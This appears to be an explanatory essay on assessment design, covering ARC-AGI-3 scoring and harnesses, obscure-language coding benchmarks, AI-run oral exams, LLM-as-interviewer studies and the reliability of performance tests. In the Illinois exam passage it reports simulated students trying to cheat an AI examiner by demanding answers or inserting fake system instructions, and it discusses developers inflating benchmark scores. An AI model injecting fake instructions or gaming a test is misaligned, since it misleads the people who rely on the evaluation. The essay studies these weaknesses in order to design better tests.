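In a trial of three private games in 2025, the best two entries explored as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting on a winning combination. ARC Prize's scoring for the full benchmark makes that strategy unprofitable by comparing the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. The score for a level is

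S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

where a is the model's number of actions and h is roughly the median for people who completed the level. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, it scores (10/20)², or 25%. If it needed 100, it would score 1%, but ARC Prize normally stops a run at five times the human number. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches people on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 3/15, or 20%. A model that finishes the whole game with twice as many actions as people scores 25%. The scores are close, although only the second model learned how to finish the game. A score in the middle of the range is therefore hard to interpret without the level-by-level results.

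### From below 1% to 100%

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* gives 7.78% as the best verified score in July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, or 99.9% with a different harness (the software around the model during the test). Faisal reports the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

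| Date | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6 Astra also beat the human baseline on 96% of levels when it used the provider's harness, and took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could finish the games. The baseline leaves out anyone who failed the level, so Astra did better than a typical successful player.

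The rise may have come from the harness supplying part of the skill, from the models becoming familiar with this kind of game, from the models becoming much better at learning, or from some combination of these.

### What the harness contributes

Models such as Astra usually write out reasoning, hidden from the user, before they answer. The standard harness carries only the model's visible notes from one move to the next. The provider's harness also keeps the hidden reasoning, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part instead of dropping it (OpenAI calls this compaction).

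OpenAI had complained about the standard arrangement in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores had puzzled the company because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI reported that keeping the model's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the scores. With those settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

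Astra's score depended heavily on the harness. With the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much the model reasoned. With the provider's harness, it was at least 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". The better result also cost less, about $19,000 for the test instead of $26,000, probably because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things.

Oddly, with the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with reasoning set to "none" (35.2%) as with it set to "low" (17.5%). One possible cause is that a model with no hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, but this is only a guess without the transcripts.

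An exam board makes a similar decision about what students may bring into the room. A calculator would ruin a test of mental arithmetic but does no harm in a physics exam that isn't testing arithmetic. The board bases its rule on what the exam is meant to measure and applies it to every student.

The provider's harness seems fairer if the test is meant to measure whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game as well as a person can. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no notepad or computer, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. The standard harness is more like testing someone with severe amnesia who has to rely on notes. It is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions, although the ranking depends partly on how well each model writes notes to itself. Gemini 4 Argon is far behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness but nearly perfect with its provider's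 harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

Some harnesses contribute much more than memory. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as evidence that the harness contained strategies for particular games. Using such a harness is closer to letting a tutor sit beside the candidate. The provider's harness doesn't fit that description, because its settings are for general use and Astra did well on nearly all the semi-private games.

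The 99% that Zeng and colleagues report in their title is harder to assess. Their harness makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happens in the game. The models' weights stayed the same, so the harness clearly made a large difference. But the score is for the public games, and when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a second model or setting and kept the better result. This would raise the overall score even if the second model or setting were no better than the first.

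### Learning, or familiarity with the format

ARC Prize believes that the first two versions of its benchmark became familiar to models, whether or not developers intended it. A developer can have a model generate and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. Keeping the test puzzles private doesn't prevent this.

While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC-AGI uses those numbers for the colours, but ARC Prize's prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or explained the numbers, so the model must have seen the format before. This doesn't show that it had seen that particular puzzle, or that it could have solved it without reasoning.

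Developers could do the same with games. They have had 25 public examples since March and may have built thousands more. Training on a wide enough variety of games might well make a model better at learning new ones. As with other reallocation, the gain in ability would be real, but narrower than "learning any skill a person can", which ARC Prize would eventually like its benchmarks to measure.

Familiarity with the format can't be the whole explanation, since knowing how these games usually work doesn't reveal the rules of a new one. Astra's records also look like those of a player learning the game. In a separate run where it could write code, it played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program for navigation, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved, checking its predictions against what it saw. A player who already knew the game wouldn't have needed to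 build up the rules in stages. This is only one public game, though, and Astra had the advantage of code tools, which the human players lacked.

ARC Prize could test the familiarity explanation more directly with data it already collects. For its games, it estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who fully understands the rules. The number of actions beyond that minimum in a first attempt roughly measures exploration. If a model plays close to the minimum from its first move, it probably recognises the game or a very similar one. If it explores early in a level and then plays efficiently, it is probably learning. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions than the human baseline, which fits either pattern because people use extra actions through poor planning as well as exploration.

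The competition, which uses the fully private games, provides a different kind of check. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. But the entrants built their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so the score is weak evidence of whether a general-purpose model can learn unfamiliar things. Better evidence comes from outside the benchmark. In the same year, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which practice on grid games could not have made possible.

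The models seem to learn the rules during the test, and the standard harness had masked some of that ability. It is unknown how much of the remaining improvement came from training on similar games. The games are small and predictable, with a definite goal, so a perfect score doesn't show how well a model learns in a messier setting. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

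### Programming in obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses very rare existing material instead of inventing new material. It sets the kind of programming problems that models solve easily in Python, but requires solutions in languages that people created mostly as jokes or curiosities. One of them, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, each a single punctuation mark. Another, Whitespace, uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

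The problems combine near and far transfer. A model that can sort a list in Python can reuse the same logic, but it has to express it in a notation that was rare in its training data. Developers also have little commercial reason to train on such languages. In early 2026, models that scored 85% to 95% on standard programming benchmarks scored between 0% and 11% on these problems. ARC-AGI-3 scores moved so far in the following six months that these figures aren't a reliable guide to current models.

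Even at the time, the low scores could be interpreted in more than one way. Most professional Python programmers would also fail if they had to write Brainfuck from memory, but that wouldn't mean they couldn't program. Giving the model a manual and an interpreter, which runs the code and shows what it does, turns the exercise into a test of preparation for future learning. It also raises the harness question again, because a model with these tools could write a Python program that translates simple instructions into Brainfuck. That would be good engineering, but it would avoid most of the difficulty that the language was meant to create.

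The protection may not last either, because obscurity keeps a language out of the training data only while no one has a reason to add it. A developer who wanted a higher score could generate training material in the same way as for ARC puzzles, using an interpreter to check any number of practice programs automatically. This would be cheaper than hiring people to write the material.

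## Oral examination

In an oral exam, the examiner can make up the next question after hearing the last answer, and so can surprise the candidate without an invented game or an obscure programming language.

Suppose a pupil says that a coat on sale for £60 after a 25% cut used to cost £80. On a written test, the pupil gets the mark. An oral examiner can also ask why the pupil didn't add 25% to £60, and then what the coat would cost if the shop took off another 25%. A pupil who had memorised the £80 would probably get stuck on the first question.

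If the examiner has b possible follow-ups after each answer and asks d of them in a row, the conversation can take bᵈ paths. Four possible follow-ups and five steps give 4⁵ = 1,024 paths, and ten steps give over a million. Preparing for only some of the follow-ups doesn't help much. A candidate who has prepared for half the follow-ups at every step has a (1/2)⁵ chance, or about 3%, of getting through five steps without improvising.

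Follow-up questions make an oral exam hard to game only if the right answer to each one depends on what came before. If the examiner only reorders a fixed list of 20 questions, a candidate can prepare all 20 answers in advance. Candidates can also steer the conversation by giving answers that invite the questions they have prepared for.

### Why written exams took over

Cambridge's BA examination began as an oral in about 1725. According to Cambridge University Library's *Senate House examination*, the university expected written answers from 1772 and introduced printed papers in 1827. Musgrave, in *when tests changed*, summarises the historian Christopher Stray's argument that as Oxford and Cambridge moved to written examinations, they also shifted from judging students' character to judging their cognitive ability.

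In Boston the change was more sudden. Spoehr's review of William J. Reese's *Testing Wars in the Public Schools* describes how examiners surprised the city's pupils in 1845 with written exams instead of the usual public questioning. Horace Mann, who ran the state's board of education, had argued for them. Lehigh University's *History of Standardized Testing* quotes his complaint that only people in the room can judge how an oral exam went. A written exam leaves a record that someone else can mark again.

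Researchers have since measured how much an oral exam result depends on the examiner. Some examiners are stricter than others, and *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations* cites a finding that this accounted for as much as 45% of the variation in scores. Challen and Zilles (2026) report in *Scalable Conversational Assessment* that examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail decisions in a British clinical exam for physicians. They also point out that written exams have a similar problem. In research from 1912 and 1913, teachers who marked identical papers gave marks dozens of points apart.

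Candidates also get different questions. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a guide to teaching medical physics, notes that follow-ups vary with the examiner and with the candidate's answers, which makes oral exams hard to standardise. But the same variation also stops candidates from relying on a script.

*Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, which covers Germany, Austria and Switzerland, warns that a candidate's appearance, nervousness, language skills and clothing can also affect a score that should reflect clinical judgement. It cites a 1985 study in which two thirds of the questions in an unstructured oral exam asked only for facts. Asking such questions orally has all the disadvantages of the format and little of its benefit.

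### Shared rubrics and short stations

An exam's reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* (Abuzied and Nabag, 2023) reviewed 24 studies in the health professions. One study found a reliability of 0.3 to 0.4 for unstructured oral exams and 0.7 to 0.8 when examiners used a structured rating procedure. Another found 0.50 for conventional oral exams and 0.80 for structured ones. Multiple-choice tests usually exceed 0.8.

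A larger review of 102 studies, *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026), gives a median of 0.75 for structured exams. It also reports that agreement between examiners rose from 0.49 to 0.82 after training or standardisation. But in *Enhancing medical assessment strategies*, examiners were inconsistent with each other in both structured and traditional exams.

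"Structured" can mean that examiners share a rubric, a list of questions, or both. A fixed list reduces b to 1, so a candidate who has heard it from a friend can prepare a script. A shared rubric makes scoring more consistent but leaves the examiner free to choose the follow-ups.

Another way to improve reliability is to replace one long conversation with several short ones, or stations, each with a new examiner and topic. One strict examiner or unlucky topic then matters less. If a single station has reliability r, the standard formula for k similar stations is

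R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, reliability is 0.63 for four stations, 0.72 for six and 0.81 for ten. This fits the estimate by Torab-Miandoab and colleagues that an oral exam needs 6 to 10 cases or examiners to reach 0.80.

Medical schools and hospitals already select applicants with interviews of this kind. *Reliability and acceptability of a five-station multiple mini-interview model* cites reliabilities of 0.73 for 8 stations, 0.76 for 9 and 0.85 for 12. These are roughly what the formula predicts, although another 12-station study found only 0.67. *Reliability and acceptability of six station multiple mini-interviews* estimates that cutting six stations to four would lower reliability from 0.80 to 0.73. *Reliability of Multiple Mini-Interviews and traditional interviews within and between institutions* found that station interviews were more reliable than traditional ones across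 five California medical schools. These figures are for admission interviews and may not hold for knowledge exams.

Short stations limit how deeply an examiner can probe each topic. An examiner with time for ten follow-ups can use them all on one topic, which gives over a million paths when b is 4. If the examiner instead covers five topics with two follow-ups each, every topic has only 16 paths, and a candidate could prepare for all of them with 80 short scripts. An exam board has to decide whether reducing luck matters more than preventing rehearsal.

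### Viva by NYU Stern

Some universities have returned to oral exams because language models can now write a good essay for a student. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes students at New York University who handed in thoughtful project reports but couldn't explain a single decision in them. Two human graders would have cost about $750 for a class of 36, so Ipeirotis and Rizakos built Viva by NYU Stern, which conducts the exam by voice and grades it automatically. They used it to give the final exam to 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026.

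A voice agent first asks about the student's own project, then discusses a case from the course. The average exam lasted 22 minutes in the first term and 30 in the second. A $99 monthly subscription covered all the speaking time, and grading cost about $0.29 per student at first and $0.96 later. Without the subscription, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40.

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 grade each transcript separately on five criteria. Each model then reads the other two models' scores and reasons and can revise its own. Claude then writes the final grade. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance. Researchers usually want a value of at least 0.80.

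| | Autumn, before revising | Autumn, after | Spring, before revising | Spring, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three models gave the same score | 29% | 74% | 49% | 86% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.90 |

The "before" figures are the fairer comparison with independent human examiners, who would also agree more after conferring. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that the models really reconsidered their scores, because the models quoted the transcript and Gemini, the most lenient, moved the most. But Gemini also started farthest from the average. In autumn the three models began at 16.3, 13.7 and 13.0 out of 20, and each moved roughly half to two thirds of the way towards the mean. They would have moved in much the same way if they had simply compromised.

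High agreement doesn't show that the grades were right, either. The instructor and a teaching assistant also graded all the autumn exams, and the instructor's grades were closest to Gemini's. After reading the stricter models' evidence, the instructor agreed with most of their points. The check was informal, and the models' arguments could as easily have misled the instructor as corrected the instructor's mistakes.

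Some of the failures would have helped anyone trying to game the exam. The prompt told the agent to choose one of eight cases at random, but the agent chose the same case in six of the first seven exams. After the researchers removed that case, one other case came up in 14 of the next 22 exams. A student who had taken the exam could have told friends which case to expect. In spring, ordinary code made the choice, and no case came up in more than 22% of exams.

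The agent also asked several questions at once in 31% of its questioning turns, a share that fell to 11% after the researchers added a check. It interrupted students who had paused to think, and students found its first voice, cloned from a professor's, aggressive and condescending.

In surveys, 83% of autumn respondents and 63% of spring respondents found the oral exam more stressful than a written one. About two thirds in each term thought it tested their actual understanding.

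Ipeirotis and Rizakos expect a scripted answer to break down within one or two follow-ups. They didn't test this, though the large number of possible question paths supports it. They also argue that a student who rehearses until they can answer any follow-up has learned the material. A second AI system feeding answers to the student through an earpiece is a more serious threat, because it can supply a new answer at every step, however many paths there are. Students took the exam at home and recorded themselves, but neither the video nor the transcript would necessarily expose a student who relayed the answers fluently.

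Typed exams make this even easier. Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built a prototype that questions students about an essay and estimates whether they wrote it. They warn that a student could paste in another model's answers, so the exam would need a supervised room. In their sample transcript, Drake defends his own essay from 2012, and the prototype reports 95% confidence that he wrote it. This one transcript doesn't show what the prototype would report for an impostor.

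### Keeping the rubric from the interviewer

An examiner who knows the answers can give them away. Challen and Zilles, at the University of Illinois, split the examiner's job between two AI agents in a text-based exam. The interviewer talks to the student but never receives the rubric. The evaluator tracks the student's progress against the rubric and tells the interviewer what to do next, such as asking for more detail or changing the topic.

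The grade depends on how much help the student needs. A student explaining the Turing test gets full credit for describing its three participants in answer to a general question, but only partial credit if the interviewer has to ask who takes part.

Challen and Zilles first tried the system on 11 simulated students, each played by a language model. The students meant to be ignorant kept showing knowledge of the Turing test, so the researchers made up a scientific method, the Korvath Procedure, that no model could have read about. All 11 then got the expected grade, including six that tried tricks such as demanding the answer or inserting fake system instructions.

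Real students were harder to grade. Eleven students made 41 attempts that didn't count towards their course grade, at a median cost of $0.27. The evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it managed to grade. When Claude Fable 5 later read the transcripts without seeing those grades, it gave the top grade to only two. GPT-5.2, the evaluator's own model, also disagreed with the original grades about two thirds of the time when the researchers had it reread the transcripts. The leniency therefore came mainly from grading during the conversation.

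Another simulated student showed how this could happen. It knew everything but volunteered nothing, so it should have earned at most the second-highest grade. The evaluator kept probing and let terms from the reference answer slip into its instructions to the interviewer, whose questions then contained part of the answer. The simulated student got the top grade, but a later reading of the whole transcript gave it the third of four grades.

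Challen and Zilles now plan to base the final grade on a second reading and to use the live grades only to steer the conversation. Human judgement doesn't settle which reading is right, because when they graded ten transcripts themselves, they agreed exactly on six.

### Language models as candidates

The same format can test a language model. In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o interview six models, including itself. GPT-4o reworded questions from existing benchmarks, gave feedback on wrong answers without revealing the right one, and asked follow-up questions. The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the models solved on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems.

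| Model | Original questions | Reworded questions | After one round of feedback | After two rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 55.3 | 44.4 | 56.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.8 | 25.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 8.2 | 23.6 | 34.6 |

Part of the drop in the second column may come from stricter marking, since the interviewer also checked the working. Feedback narrowed the gap between GPT-4o and Llama from 19 points to 8. Using feedback is a valuable skill, but weaker models make more mistakes and so get more hints. As in the Illinois exam, the score partly reflects the interviewer's help.

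Kim and colleagues also trained models on the test questions to see whether the interview would reveal the contamination. Contaminated versions of one small model, OLMoE, averaged 69% on the original questions and 12% on the reworded ones, while clean versions scored 8% and 5%. This is strong evidence that rewording questions reveals contamination, but the comparison did not involve the interview's follow-up questions.

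The follow-ups caught few lucky answers. After solving a MATH problem, the six models got between 82% and 99% of the follow-ups right. GPT-4o scored the 99%, with GPT-4o as its examiner. It was also the strongest model, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but the result would have been more convincing with a different examiner. *JudgeAgent* (2025) instead makes follow-ups easier or harder depending on how well the model has just done.

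In a medical viva, the candidate has to ask questions as well as answer them. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces VivaBench, which tests models in this way. Physicians reviewed its 990 cases, which are based on published reports. The model gets a short description of a patient, then asks about symptoms and requests physical examinations before giving a provisional diagnosis. It can then order scans and laboratory tests before giving a final diagnosis. Software looks up the answer to each request in the case record.

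| Model | Correct after asking for information (%) | Correct with the full record (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 32 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23 | 61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 | 52 |
| Qwen 3 | 21 | 47 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 16 | 60 |

Grok 3 Mini nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 when given the full record, but it did much worse when it had to ask for the information. A written test would not have shown this difference.

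Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort the failures. In 348 cases the tested model had pursued unsuitable diagnoses, in 291 it had settled on a diagnosis too early, and in 90 it had ordered inadequate tests. DeepSeek-R1 averaged only two rounds of questions and examinations per case. Models also tended to become more confident in any diagnosis they kept, whether or not it was right.

Poor questioning may explain only part of the gap. The cases come from public reports that could be in the training data, and a model is more likely to recognise a report when given all the details at once. A sensible request for a test can also yield nothing useful if the original report didn't mention that test. Doctors would presumably do worse with partial information too, so the gap alone doesn't show that models are worse than people at asking questions. Chiu and colleagues ran each model only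 once, and all six are now much weaker than the best available models.

### Explaining a concept and using it

Oral examiners rely on explanation because a student who can explain an idea in their own words and under questioning can usually use it. That link is weaker for a language model, which is trained on countless explanations and can produce a fluent one on almost any subject. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) documents cases in which models answer the key questions about a concept correctly without understanding it, and describes such failures as pervasive.

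*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on problems from a graduate economics exam, some with a red herring added. When the models had to explain their answers, the results showed how widely fluency and correctness can differ.

| | Right answer | Correct reasoning | Coherent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original problems | 62% | 58% | 86% |
| Problems with a red herring | 49% | 46% | 85% |

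The red herring lowered the models' accuracy by 13 points but the coherence of their explanations by only about one point, so an examiner who judged them on coherence would hardly have noticed its effect. Asking for an explanation also raised accuracy on the original problems from 55% to 62%, so the request changes the performance an examiner is trying to measure.

A better check is to compare what a model says about a concept with how it uses the concept. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes tests in which a model first produces something that depends on a concept, then evaluates that output under a related prompt that calls for the same concept. The score is how often the two uses agree. Agreement isn't enough, because a model can misunderstand a concept in the same way both times.

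*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies a similar idea to behaviour. It asks a model how it handles a type of request, such as those involving discrimination, and separately gives it a request of that type. The model can't see either answer while producing the other, so it can't adjust one to match the other. A human examiner can't isolate answers in this way because students remember what they said earlier. But *Self-CTRL* is meant to train models to be consistent, so evaluators would need comparisons of their own.

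Follow-up questions can still catch a model that has only memorised an answer, as long as they change something that matters. They won't make a model run out of answers, as they would a student with a script, because it can write a new one on any of the 1,024 paths. The most useful follow-ups therefore ask the model to do something with the idea, such as predict a result or find the case where a rule fails. In the coat example, the new price after a second discount is better evidence than another paragraph about percentages.

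Such questions also reduce the influence of the examiner's taste, because software can check many of the answers. This matters when the examiner is a language model. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to give longer answers higher scores when it marked single replies (a correlation of 0.37), although the link weakened over the course of an interview. They also list AI judges' preference for their own output as a known fault.

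An evaluator can easily hold ten conversations with a model instead of one. This averages out the effect of unlucky questions, but if the same examiner conducts all ten, its biases remain. An examiner that is equally lenient with every model doesn't change the ranking, but it makes a fixed pass mark easier to reach. An examiner that favours long answers or its own family of models can change the ranking, and the scores may still look very reliable.

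## Performance assessment on realistic work

In a performance assessment, candidates do a task instead of describing how they would do it, and someone judges their work. For example, a medical student might take a patient's history, a pupil might wire a circuit, or an accountant might prepare a report.

The main argument for this kind of test is that practising for it means practising the work. A pupil who spends a term designing experiments because the exam includes one learns to design experiments, whereas memorising the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 teaches almost no geometry. School reformers in the US relied heavily on this argument around 1990. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) summarises their reasoning that if tests demanded higher-order thinking, teachers would change what they taught and achievement would rise.

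The argument depends on the tasks being a fair sample of the work and on candidates getting equal help. Vermont had trouble with both.

### Vermont's portfolios

Vermont was the first state to build its statewide assessment around portfolios, which it introduced in all participating schools in 1991–92. Fourth- and eighth-graders collected their work in mathematics and writing over the year. In mathematics, each pupil submitted five to seven "best pieces", and teachers from other classes scored them on seven criteria, each on a four-point scale.

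The research organisation RAND evaluated the programme, and its surveys suggest that teaching changed. *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (Koretz, Stecher and colleagues, 1994) reports that 83% of fourth-grade teachers spent more time on problem-solving techniques than before the portfolios, and 89% spent more on writing about mathematics. About half of all the teachers surveyed thought their pupils were learning mathematics better as a result. But 65% of the fourth-grade teachers spent less time on computation, so teachers were reallocating time between topics, though mostly in ways the state wanted.

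The scores were much less useful, because raters disagreed about the same work. In *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993) measured how similarly two raters ranked pupils, on a scale from 0 (no agreement beyond chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The portfolio averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.43. On the state's ordinary writing test, where every pupil answered the same question, the figures were 0.75 in fourth grade and 0.67 in eighth.

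Mathematics raters gave a portfolio the same score about 60% of the time, but some of that agreement was due to chance. On one eighth-grade criterion, they agreed on 89% of portfolios, but only because nearly every student got the lowest score. Pairing the scores at random would have produced 85% agreement.

The variety of the work probably made scoring harder. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1993), in *Can Portfolios Assess Student Performance and Influence Instruction?*, found 154 different tasks in 100 mathematics portfolios from just six classes, and raters had to apply the same criteria to all of them. Training may have contributed too. The evaluators heard that many writing teachers had learned to treat scores one point apart as "close enough", even though the scale had only four points.

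Agreement between raters improved the following year in mathematics, but hardly at all in writing. If the state had added up all the mathematics criteria into one score, reliability between raters would have risen from 0.60 to 0.72 in fourth grade and from 0.53 to 0.79 in eighth.

Better scoring couldn't fix the problem of unequal help, because two raters could agree perfectly on the quality of a piece without knowing how much of it was the pupil's work. In 1993, 71% of fourth-grade teachers barred parents and anyone else outside school from helping with best pieces, but only 39% of eighth-grade teachers did. Pupils in about 17% of classrooms didn't revise their pieces at all, while in another 15% they spent more than a full lesson revising each one. Only about a fifth of teachers required pupils to say what help they had received.

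Teachers also influenced scores by choosing the tasks. Some portfolio scorers said that certain teachers set work that was too easy for the grade, apparently because it gave pupils a better chance to show the qualities on the scoring sheet. Using realistic work doesn't prevent gaming if people with a stake in the score can choose which work is scored.

Some of the unequal help was good teaching, since struggling pupils need more help than confident ones. Vermont wanted the same portfolios to improve lessons and to compare schools, and these aims conflicted. RAND's *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995) concludes that the programme had promising effects on instruction but had largely failed to produce high-quality data about pupils' performance.

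### Timed stations for doctors

Medical schools avoid most of these problems with the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, which Ronald Harden developed in the 1970s. Candidates rotate through timed stations, each with a different clinical problem. At one they might take a history from an actor trained to play a patient, while an examiner fills in a checklist or gives an overall rating. All candidates face the same problems for the same length of time, without outside help. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* cites research in which people couldn't tell trained actors from real patients.

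Even so, the scores are often not very reliable. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, combined results from 39 studies and found an average reliability of 0.66 across stations. Reliability was higher in exams with more stations and in exams with more examiners at each station. Scores for communication skills varied more from station to station than scores for clinical skills.

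The formula for combining short oral exams also applies to OSCEs. Raising an OSCE's reliability from 0.66 to the usual target of 0.80 takes about twice as many stations of the same kind, and raising it from 0.55 takes more than three times as many.

Organisers can fit in more stations by making each one shorter, but this makes the work less realistic. *Objective Structured Clinical Examinations (OSCEs), psychiatry and the Clinical assessment of Skills* describes an exam for surgical trainees whose reliability exceeded 0.80 with 38 stations in three hours, or about four and a half minutes per station. A candidate can't do much more than start a consultation in that time. The paper also describes an alternative with eight longer stations over four hours. It concludes that an OSCE usually needs at least four hours of testing to be reliable.

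### Why a few tasks give unstable scores

People who do well on one realistic task often do badly on another that seems to need the same skill. Shavelson and colleagues studied this with data from schools and the US military. In one science task, pupils tested which of three paper towels held the most water. In another, they tested whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry places. Some pupils did well on the towel task and badly on the bug task, and others did the reverse.

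The table shows how much of the variation in scores came from people doing better on some tasks than others, beyond general differences between people or between tasks. It also shows the reliability of a single task marked by one rater, and how many tasks would be needed to reach a reliability of 0.80.

| Group | Variation from person and task together | Reliability of one task | Tasks needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
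| Pupils, science investigations | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Differences between raters were negligible in all five groups. This is the opposite of what happened in Vermont, probably because these raters were well trained and marked everyone on the same tasks.

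Generalizability theory separates the sources of error in a score and predicts what would happen with more tasks or more raters. Suppose every pupil does the same t tasks and the same r raters mark all of them. The reliability of the average score for ranking pupils is

G = Vₚ / (Vₚ + Vₚₜ/t + Vₚᵣ/r + Vₑ/(t × r))

Vₚ is the variance between the average scores pupils would get over all possible tasks and raters. Vₚₜ measures how much pupils' relative standing changes from task to task, and Vₚᵣ how much it changes from rater to rater. Vₑ is the remaining variance.

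Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, works through the California science test, in which pupils spent about 15 minutes on each of five tasks, such as finding out why fish were dying in a lake. The estimates are 0.298 for Vₚ, 0.493 for Vₚₜ, 0 for Vₚᵣ and 0.148 for Vₑ. With five tasks and three raters,

G = 0.298 / (0.298 + 0.493/5 + 0/3 + 0.148/15) = 0.73

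Putting other numbers into the formula shows why extra raters help so little.

| | 1 rater | 3 raters | Unlimited raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 task | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 5 tasks | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 10 tasks | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Extra raters reduce only the terms divided by r, and the largest source of error isn't one of them. If a pupil happens to be bad at the fish task, more raters will still agree that the pupil did badly. Five tasks with three raters take 15 markings per pupil and give 0.73, whereas ten tasks with one rater take only ten and give 0.82. But ten tasks take each pupil two and a half hours.

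Some reformers blamed the result on the tasks being too different from one another. Shavelson and colleagues reply that making the tasks more alike could make them less representative of the subject. Similarity doesn't solve the problem either, because pupils' results varied a good deal even between six "mystery boxes" whose contents they all had to work out by connecting a circuit.

A pupil's score also depends on the day of the test. When 26 pupils did the towel and bug tasks in May and again in October, many were better at one task the first time and at the other the second time. The group was small and mostly scored high, so the exact figures mean little. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999) explains that researchers usually give each task only once, so they can't tell whether a pupil did badly because the task didn't suit them or because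 they had a bad day. Giving more tasks on different days helps with both problems.

Performance assessments seem to measure something that written questions miss. Shavelson and colleagues gave the same science problems in four forms, and scores on any two forms had an average correlation of only 0.42. Pupils' notebooks were a good substitute for watching them work, but short-answer questions weren't.

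### GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests AI models on professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, the team chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that most of the work was digital.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a brief, often with reference files, and a finished product made by a professional, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering design. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and each takes a professional seven hours on average. OpenAI published the briefs and files for 220 of them, five from each occupation.

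Other experts in the occupation score a model by comparing its work with the professional's, without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The experts can sometimes guess, because models' work has recognisable features and xAI's Grok occasionally included its own name.

Two experts agreed 71% of the time. Coin tosses would have agreed about half the time, so 71% is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, though the comparison is rough because experts could also call a tie. Their level of agreement is closer to Vermont's than to the California science test's, for similar reasons. The products differ widely, and experts judge style and layout as well as accuracy. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

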